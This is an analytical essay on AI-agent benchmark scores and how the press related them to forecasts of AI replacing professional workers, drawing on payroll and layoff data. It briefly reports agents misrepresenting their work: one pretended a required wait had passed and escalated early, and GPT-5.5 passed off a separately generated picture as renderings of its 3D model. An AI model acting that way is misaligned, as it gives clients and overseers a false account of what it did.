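Without a human baseline for the whole exam, it is unclear how far behind experts an agent that passes 24% of the public tasks is. The agent would be far behind if second experts passed 90%, but more than halfway to their score if strict tolerances, disputed judgments and misnamed files held them to 40%. Nobody has published the evidence to choose between these figures, and a five-hour limit might lower the experts' score further.

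The College Fix could have avoided the problem by changing one word to "reliable". In the June talk, Sun and colleagues said agents were "nowhere near reliable" on the kinds of professional work that ALE covers. That is true of an agent that fails about three tasks in four, however well people would do on the same tasks.

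## The forecasts of replacement and what the score says about them

PYMNTS compared the agents with a prediction instead of with people. The forecasts behind that prediction are more cautious than the article's version, and they don't all predict the same thing.

### Who predicted what

The forecast closest to Sun's description comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI could surpass people "in almost everything" within two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Windows Central quotes him as saying "I don't know if it'll be 2027" and adding that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He expected AI to beat all humans at everything, "even robotics", only "eventually".

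Ars Technica shortened Amodei's forecast for a headline. Slashdot repeated that headline in *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*, including its date, "Shortly After 2027". When Sun and colleagues mentioned the forecast in their June talk, they used nearly the same words as the headline, but with "will" instead of "could". They added their own reservation about the timeline but left out Amodei's.

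Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI may be more capable than everyone "in only 1–2 years", and that it will "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". He made the capability forecast conditional on AI continuing to improve at its recent exponential pace, which he called "not certain".

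Amodei gave a shorter timeline for what AI will be able to do than for its effects on jobs. Press reports did not always keep the details. Fortune (2026) wrote that Amodei, back in Davos that month, had repeated a prediction that AI would take over software engineers' work within a year and "eliminate half of all white-collar jobs" in five years. "Eliminate" is stronger than "disrupt", and "all white-collar jobs" covers far more people than entry-level ones. Amodei may have spoken more boldly in Davos than in the essay, or Fortune may have simplified what he said.

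OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. In February 2026, Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks in computer-based office work within 12 to 18 months, meaning by August 2027 at the latest.

Of these forecasts, only Altman's had reached its deadline when Berkeley released ALE. It was also the most modest, since a few agents doing useful work at a few companies would largely meet it. By PYMNTS's own count, 7% of US finance chiefs use agents in daily operations. That is arguably an example, though they may not have been doing so by the date Altman gave.

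### Tasks, jobs and employment

The forecasts contain three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Who comes closest to making it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most work tasks | Suleyman, for office work by mid-2027 | Trials on a fair sample of tasks |
| AI can do whole jobs without help | Amodei, for almost everything around 2027 | Agents filling the same posts as people for months |
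| Employers will need fewer people | Amodei, for half of entry-level office jobs within five years | Records of hiring, pay and layoffs |

ALE is relevant to the claim about tasks. An ALE project is much larger than a typical exam question, so passing one is better evidence about work than answering a question correctly. But the agent receives the project ready-made. In most professional jobs, somebody also has to find out what the client needs, decide which work comes first, and answer for the result a year later.

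PYMNTS narrowed "almost all jobs" in Sun's quotation to "most knowledge jobs", which is sensible because ALE covers only computer work. But it also changed "surpass" to "replace", which turned a forecast about ability into one about employment. If Sun was referring to Amodei's forecast, PYMNTS also gave the job losses roughly the date Amodei had given for the technology.

Amodei had made a similar connection, though, so an editor could reasonably treat replacement as part of the same story. Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass “almost all humans at almost everything”*, a copy of the Ars Technica article, reports that Amodei went on to discuss machines able to replace all human labor. He said people would have to "sit down and figure it out" once economic value no longer depended on human work. But he raised replacement as a consequence society would face at some point, and gave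 no date for it in that passage.

### What a score from June 2026 can test

The best configuration failed about three in four of ALE's projects, which is good evidence against the belief, in mid-2026, that companies could already hand professional projects to an agent and use whatever came back. Some enthusiasts and software vendors probably believed this, and for them "reality check" is a fair description.

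The exam was held in June 2026, so its results can neither verify nor refute a forecast for 2027, though Sun said the team had built it to verify such a forecast. Someone who expects very fast progress also expects agents to fail many tasks a year or two before they succeed, so a low score is compatible with the forecast. It would count against the forecast only if we also knew that scores were rising too slowly to reach a high level in time.

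Even in December 2027, ALE could not show whether agents had surpassed people unless somebody had measured a human baseline by then.

A very high score would not show that agents will replace workers either, although Sun and colleagues come close to suggesting that it would. They write that agents saturating benchmarks like this one would indicate that AI could do the underlying work "at a level sufficient for real industrial adoption". Adoption requires that ability, but it also depends on what the agent costs, who is liable for its mistakes, and whether a company's customers and regulators will accept its use, which may take years to work out.

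### Ten workers and an agent

A job consists of many tasks. An employer still needs people for the tasks an agent fails at, but may need fewer of them if the agent succeeds at others. A 75% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of workers are safe, or that all of them are because no agent can do a whole job, though many readers would probably infer one or the other.

An economics researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to work this out for their own job. Claude Code could build a working web page for a complex economic model, but factual errors and missing components made the page unusable. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing this task properly on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. The researcher put the chance of AI analyzing data and writing a publishable article about the results by the end of 2026 at 5%. AI would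 have to succeed at every such task to replace the researcher, but it could do much less and still let three researchers do the work of four.

In an invented example, ten people in an office each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. An agent can do a quarter of the work, so it takes over 100 hours. Somebody has to check its output, which takes half as long as doing the work would have, or 50 hours. The office saves the other 50 hours a week, equal to the time of one and a quarter workers. Just under nine people can now do the work of ten, even though the agent cannot do anybody's whole job.

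This assumes that the manager knows in advance which work the agent will get right, and an overall pass rate doesn't show that. Suppose the manager hands over everything and the agent gets a quarter of it right. The staff spend 200 hours checking all the output and another 300 redoing what failed. That is 500 hours for work that used to take 400, so the office would have to hire two or three more people.

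With *p* for the share of the work that the agent gets right and *c* for the time needed to check a piece of work, as a share of the time needed to do it, the saving is:

> if the manager can pick the right work: *p* × (1 − *c*)
>
> if the agent attempts everything: *p* − *c*

At a pass rate of 24%, giving the agent every task saves time only if checking its work takes less than 24% of the time needed to do the work. A reviewer can easily check that quickly when a file is missing, but not when the mistakes are subtle, like those Benjamin Liu described. This example is crude because it treats failed work as worthless and assumes that all tasks are equally long. Still, it suggests that how much time a company saves depends at least as much on checking, and on knowing where the agent is reliable, as on the headline score. It also supports PYMNTS's advice to use agents for narrow tasks, though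 PYMNTS did not give this reason.

The office that saved 50 hours would not necessarily shrink. If its lower costs brought in about 14% more business, it would need all ten people again. Otherwise, it could cut a post by not replacing the next person who left. Nobody would be laid off, but someone just out of college would have one fewer job to apply for.

### Thousands of smaller tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested AI on more ordinary work than ALE's projects. It started from the task descriptions in O*NET, the government database that the Berkeley team also used. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a person's time. The researchers then collected written examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 attempted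 each example.

People with experience of the work rated every answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably see it. A rating of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of the answers reached that level, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

These figures are much higher than ALE's, even though many of the models were older. Legal work had the lowest share of usable answers of any job family, and that was still 49.8%. But the tasks were easier for a language model because it had to write a text answer, whereas an ALE agent has to operate software and produce correct files. A human rater may also miss a wrong number that ALE's code would catch.

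In the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues found that when a task took people ten times as long, the chance of a usable answer fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. This is another reason to doubt that length alone explains the agents' failures. It does not disprove PYMNTS's claim that agents struggle with long work, because a text task that takes a day is quite different from a day of running engineering software.

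The press framed this study in opposite ways within two days. On 2 April, HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) compared the findings with Amodei's forecast, as PYMNTS would later compare ALE with a similar one. On 3 April, Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) said in its headline that "Most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'" and told worried workers that they would likely be reassured. In the July version of the paper, only about 10% of the answers were usable but below the average worker's standard. The April figures may have been different, but "just" is hard to reconcile with a study in which about half the answers matched an average worker.

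Mertens and colleagues also found that the failure rate of leading models on these tasks was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They forecast that, if this continues, models will give usable answers 88–97% of the time by 2030 and beat an average worker's answers 78–91% of the time. The researchers consider this a fast scenario, because progress could slow down. It is still slower than Amodei's forecast that AI will be better than almost everyone at almost everything around 2027.

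Their rate of improvement shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed pace. If the best agent had failed 76% of ALE tasks in June 2026 and the failure rate fell at the same pace, agents would still fail about half of the tasks at the end of 2027. ALE scores have risen faster than that since July, and if the faster pace continued, agents would fail far fewer tasks by then.

The study measures whether AI could do the tasks. Mertens and colleagues write that large effects on the labor market "could arise" if companies adopt the technology widely, but they did not study whether companies do.

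### Which work the benchmarks cover

Testing a forecast about "almost all jobs" requires tests that cover almost all jobs, and those barely exist. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with a total of 72,342 tasks, with US employment. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET, and people who checked some of the matches agreed with about nine in ten.

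Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. The researchers estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%. The skills tested were mostly finding information and working with computers. The benchmarks largely ignored dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

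This supports the Berkeley team's case for building ALE, which deliberately covers fields such as law and manufacturing. It may also help explain the boldest forecasts. People who run AI companies mostly see AI used for programming and tested on benchmarks full of it. AI has improved fastest at programming, and they may expect it to improve as quickly at other work.

Wang and colleagues think that researchers choose tasks largely for convenience, favoring work that is easy to describe in writing and check. ALE is broader than earlier benchmarks, but it too includes only work with a checkable result. Nobody has measured whether agents would do even worse on the parts of a job that can't be graded, and language models are fairly good at some of those parts, such as answering a customer politely.

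The comparison shows what researchers have tested, and AI may do well or badly in the fields they haven't. The benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined offer very little evidence for a confident forecast about law or management in either direction.

### Young workers in the payroll data

Employers' records are a better way to find out whether employers are replacing people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly automate.

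They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

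Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. The invented office shrank the same way, by leaving a post empty. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Many editors could learn from the title of their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which ends with the growth of the gap to 19% and so gives the reassuring finding and the worrying one together.

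Other economists disagree. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo asked "where is the AI jobs crisis?" and blamed young people's difficulties on a labor market in which companies neither hire nor fire much, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. A general slowdown in hiring would hurt people looking for a first job, but it doesn't by itself explain why young people in exposed occupations fell behind while employment of others the same age grew by 10%. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that whatever is happening isn't going away.

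The payroll data end in June 2026, the month in which Berkeley released ALE. By then, young workers in exposed occupations had already fallen well behind, even though the best agent still failed three professional projects in four. Either AI can reduce hiring long before it can complete an expert's project, or something other than AI is responsible for much of the gap. In both cases, a new graduate can't learn much from the low pass rate about the chance of finding work.

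### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, an average of about 5,000 a month. The monthly numbers vary greatly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and keeps a similar count, recorded 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

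The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. If the payroll study is right that most of the effect comes through hiring, the count misses most of it.

The count can also be too high. A company may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI rather than that its sales are weak, or it may lay people off to pay for AI that does not do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles," whether or not it was replacing the individual jobs. The 208,000 is therefore a count of what companies said, and the number of people who lost their jobs because AI could do their work might be lower or higher.

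In October Goldman estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but thought the layoffs would probably wait for a recession, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The bank found that companies have historically saved such layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, workers could keep their jobs for years after software can do them, so the low October figure doesn't settle whether AI will replace them.

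The bank's December analysis also produced two different headlines. Lichtenberg compared the 208,000 layoffs with an estimated 319,000 extra data center construction jobs, which makes AI look like a source of jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) led with the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Both articles reported Goldman's figures accurately. Both also fit the bank's description of the effects in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

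### Who writes the code at Anthropic

Amodei's company, Anthropic, offers the clearest case of AI taking over a task while people keep the job. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's IPO prospectus. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* ("Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September"), adds that engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing code line by line.

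Anthropic still employs software engineers, but they now mostly do things other than write code. Someone who defined a software engineer in 2024 as a person who writes code would have to conclude that Claude had nearly replaced these engineers. Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development as a whole, a much lower figure (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

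Amodei said in January 2026 that AI would replace software engineers' work within a year. This forecast is hard to judge because "work" could mean writing code or the whole job. By September, it had largely come true at Anthropic for writing code, but not for the whole job.

The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes, and does not give the share of Claude's code that went into use without human edits. Writing 45 times as much code also does not mean producing 45 times as much useful software. Anthropic has an interest in impressing investors, and it uses its own product unusually heavily, so other companies may be far behind it. Even so, the figure helps correct the ALE headlines, because it shows an AI system doing most of a skilled task at a large company in the same year.

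### What the researchers expect

Sun and colleagues discuss employment in a short statement at the end of the paper. In the October version, they acknowledge that agents pass only a small fraction of the tasks, but expect agents to improve with better data and training methods. They warn that agents "may reshape labor markets, particularly entry-level roles" held by people with bachelor's or doctoral degrees, much as machines once disrupted blue-collar work. They hope ALE will give governments, schools, employers and workers early signs of the change so they can prepare and create new roles.

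Readers could hardly have guessed from the two July headlines that the researchers held this view. The College Fix came closer to it in its interview with Sun, who expected routine occupations to face disruption first, even at low pass rates. PYMNTS opened with replacement but did not report what the researchers expected to happen to jobs.

The statement gives no date or number of jobs, and it says only that agents "may" have this effect. It is much more cautious than Amodei's forecasts, but the group it describes as most at risk is the same as in the essay. The payroll study also points to this group.

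But ALE does not seem well suited to providing early warning about entry-level work. Sun and colleagues looked for projects that take an expert substantial time and rejected small jobs such as applying a color filter to a video. Employers often give such jobs to their newest employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the easily checked, procedural tasks that used to justify hiring beginners. If they are right, agents could take over much of a junior employee's work before their scores on ALE's hardest tasks rise.

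## The same headline on earlier tests, and how the scores moved

PYMNTS had run a similar story in May 2025, fourteen months before its article on ALE, under the headline "Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work? New Study Says Not Yet". The study was TheAgentCompany, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere simulated a small software firm.

AI models played the firm's 17 employees, including a chief technology officer and an HR manager. The agents being tested had to use internal websites, write code and message their colleagues to complete 175 tasks in software, project management, finance and HR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 24% of the tasks at an average cost of $6.34 each. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 11.4%. PYMNTS called 24% "a failing grade in any high school", but schools set exams that most students can pass, which benchmark designers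 have no reason to do.

The highlights at the top of the PYMNTS article said that AI models struggle with simple things like closing a pop-up window. Further down, co-author Yufan Song explained that the agent couldn't see the pop-up because it had received the web page as text. An agent that could see the page didn't have this problem. The highlights appear above the site's registration form and the explanation below it, so people who didn't register saw the claim without the explanation.

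Another co-author, Boxuan Li, gave a better example of poor judgment. In one task, the agent had to message a colleague, wait ten minutes for a reply, and then take the matter to the chief executive. The agent pretended the ten minutes had passed and went straight to the chief executive.

The researchers also found that agents did better at software engineering than at administrative work, which most people would consider easier. PYMNTS reported this in 2025 as a reversal of conventional wisdom. It later wrote in a subheading of its ALE article that agents handle simpler tasks well, which is true only if "simpler" means simpler for an agent.

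### Two scores of 24%

In the October version of the ALE paper, Codex with GPT-5.5 also passed 24% of the tasks. These 2026 tasks were projects that had typically taken experts days or weeks, while the 2025 test used office work at an imaginary company, so the matching scores don't show that agents had made no progress in the meantime.

A proper comparison would need the same model on both tests. The closest available evidence is from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed only 9.9% of ALE's tasks in the OpenClaw harness, according to Sun and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the winner of the 2025 test, is several versions older and would presumably have scored even lower. Unlike TheAgentCompany, ALE gives the agent no colleagues to message, so it can't show whether agents have become any better at working with them.

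A model's score depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of OSWorld, a test of computer use whose tasks take a person about two minutes. The same model completed 20.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, the test's successor, where the typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, concludes that agents are "still far from professional-level computer use", which is close to what Dawn Song wrote about ALE. It has somewhat better grounds for comparing agents with people, because two annotators independently completed every task before it entered the test. But the annotators weren't necessarily professionals. About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who had learned the relevant fields partly from YouTube tutorials.

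### Freelance projects and the 97% failure rate

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if a paying client would consider its work at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

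The best agent at launch, from the Chinese company Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects, mostly cheap ones. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* reported that it earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or about 1.2%, and said that agents "overwhelmingly fail" at such projects.

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* said that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". One of its subheadings was "The $140,000 Reality Check", and Snorkel AI later called the ALE results a "reality check" too. The 97% was accurate, even slightly low, but the word "tasks" understates the size of the projects, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average.

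The article also advised readers to mention the study to anyone who said AI would replace all remote workers within five years. The study's lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, however, told Tech Brew that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs but that "things could look very different in five years".

The scores rose a good deal in less than a year. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.17%, or ten projects. In July 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best rate had reached 16.1%, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the same figure for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now puts it at 15.8%, or 38 projects, which differs from the 16.1% figure by less than one project.

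A writer using the July result would have had to change "fail at 97%" to "fail at 84%", but could still have correctly said that agents fail at most freelance projects.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents stronger tools, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The new figure is the better measure of what agents can do at their best, but it exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

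GPT-5.5, the model behind both of the July headlines, finished slightly ahead of Fable 5 on ALE. On the Remote Labor Index, with the improved setup, it completed 15 projects (6.3%) to Fable 5's 38. The larger budget and the filters that diverted some of Fable 5's work on ALE may explain some of the difference. Even so, a report based on the Remote Labor Index would have named a different winner from one based on ALE, and given a very different failure rate for "AI".

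One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why the test uses human judges. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model and an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the picture didn't come from the model. When the researchers tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did.

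Evidence is mixed on PYMNTS's claim that agents struggle with long work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on the projects that had taken people longer, but *OSWORLD 2.0* found that completion fell close to zero on the longest tasks. It also found that agents lost track of constraints and skipped checks, much as PYMNTS described.

The grading may explain part of the disagreement. The average OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to miss one, while a client judging a whole advertisement may overlook a small mistake. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, which fits this explanation. PYMNTS's claim is therefore probably right for work where every detail must be correct, but doubtful as a general rule.

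In mid-November, about four months after Fable 5's result, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* still described scores on the test as "in the low single-digit percentages". Epoch AI specialises in tracking such numbers, so readers can hardly expect a general news site to update its old stories.

### ALE scores since July

Comparing newer agents with those in the July articles takes some care because the leaderboard switched from the original test to version 1.1, which has a different set of tasks, in late October. The table shows the share of tasks each agent passed, using the archived leaderboard from Sun and colleagues and the newer one from Snorkel AI.

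| Agent | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 26.6% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code | not listed | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | not listed | 45.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harness not given) | not listed | 46.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (harness not given) | not listed | 47.5% |

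The fairest comparison is among the three OpenAI models that ran the original tasks in Codex. Their pass rate rose from 26.6% to 34.2%, or about 12 more tasks. OpenAI was also updating Codex during these months, so changes to the harness may account for some of the increase.

GPT-5.5 has no score on version 1.1, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5% on that version can't be compared with the figures in the July headlines. Some of the apparent rise, from passing a quarter of the exam to passing nearly half, comes from the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored eight points higher on version 1.1 than on the original, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on both. Because the difference varies so much between models, a score on one version can't be converted into a score on the other.

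Even the same agent can have different scores on the original tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 26.6% on the archived leaderboard and 24.0% in the October paper. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 27.0% on the leaderboard and 15.8% in the paper. That leaderboard run apparently cost about twice as much, which suggests the researchers reran the agent with different settings. A gain of two or three points from one model to the next therefore means little, though a gain of eight or more on the same leaderboard is harder to dismiss.

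By October, the best agent was failing about three in five of the original tasks, compared with three in four in PYMNTS's headline. The College Fix's "below 25%" was even more out of date. Seventeen configurations on the archived leaderboard score above 25%, including Codex with GPT-5.5, which had the top score in the article.

Reaching the July level of performance also became much cheaper. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, running in Claude Code, passed 29.6% of the tasks for $91, while Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $602 on the same leaderboard.

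Scores on the hardest tier have risen too. On the archived leaderboard, 24 of 45 configurations pass at least one of the tier's 38 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes six. Progress is slow, but it is no longer true that every leading agent scores 0%.

Developers' announcements can make the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a mean score of 59.3% on "Agents' Last Exam", which includes partial credit. GPT-5.5's mean score in Codex was 47.9% on the archived leaderboard, so the gain was about 11 points. Readers who compare 59.3% with PYMNTS's 26.2%, which is a different measure, would think the score had more than doubled in a few months. A company announcing a model has reason to choose the measure with the higher number, and an editor writing about failure has the opposite incentive.

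### Why new tests start with low scores

Snorkel AI collects its leaderboards under the title *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* and says it builds benchmarks around "the tasks today's agents still break down on". One version of the page mentions nine archived benchmarks. Agents were still failing most of the tasks in ALE's original version when Snorkel AI later archived it too, presumably because version 1.1 had replaced it.

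Some tests also drop individual tasks once agents master them. Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, dropped eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on an earlier version of the test. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.6% on version 3.0.

Suppose researchers release a new test every January, and the best agent passes 20% of its tasks. By December the best agent passes 60%, so they replace the test with a harder one, on which the best agent again passes 20%. A newspaper that covers each launch will report every January that AI fails four tasks out of five. Each story will be true, but someone who reads only those stories will think that AI hasn't improved in years.

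A reporter today could write a harsher story than PYMNTS did in July. MBABench 2.0 tests agents on building financial models in spreadsheets, and the best result on its 101 tasks is 15.8%, according to Snorkel AI. "AI Agents Fail 5 Out of 6 Finance Tasks" would be an accurate headline. The top score belongs to OpenAI's Astra in Codex, which is from a newer generation than the one PYMNTS wrote about.

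Rising scores do get some coverage. The Decoder put the rise on the Remote Labor Index in its headline, and Clark covered it in a newsletter about AI research, but both have readers who already follow the field. A few examples can't show whether general news outlets are less likely to report a rising score than a low first one. Testing that would require counting each benchmark's coverage at its launch and afterwards.

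### Why researchers need hard tests

The way researchers choose tests doesn't make the low scores wrong. In June 2026 the best agent failed about three in four of ALE's public tasks. The freelance work also has limits. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's projects as examples of progress, but says a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished.

Easy tests can mislead readers too. *OSWORLD 2.0* points out that the 83.5% score on the older version suggests computer use is "largely solved". A reporter relying on that test could have announced that AI had nearly mastered office software, while the same model was failing four in five of the longer tasks. A test that agents nearly always pass also can't show further improvement. The jump from six freelance projects to 38 was visible because the Remote Labor Index had left so much room for improvement.

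Higher scores will need the same caution as low ones. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these tests to accompany real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so they say high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions. The same is true of ALE, so a headline saying AI can now do half of professional work would misrepresent version 1.1 about as badly as some readers probably misread the July headlines.

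A reporter can avoid much of this by giving the previous score. The Decoder did so in its headline, reporting that the rate was up from 2.5 percent eight months earlier. A new test has no previous score, which is one reason stories about new tests so often read as stories of failure. By late July, however, ALE had a second result, so PYMNTS could have written that the best agent passed 31% of experts' projects, up from about a quarter in June.
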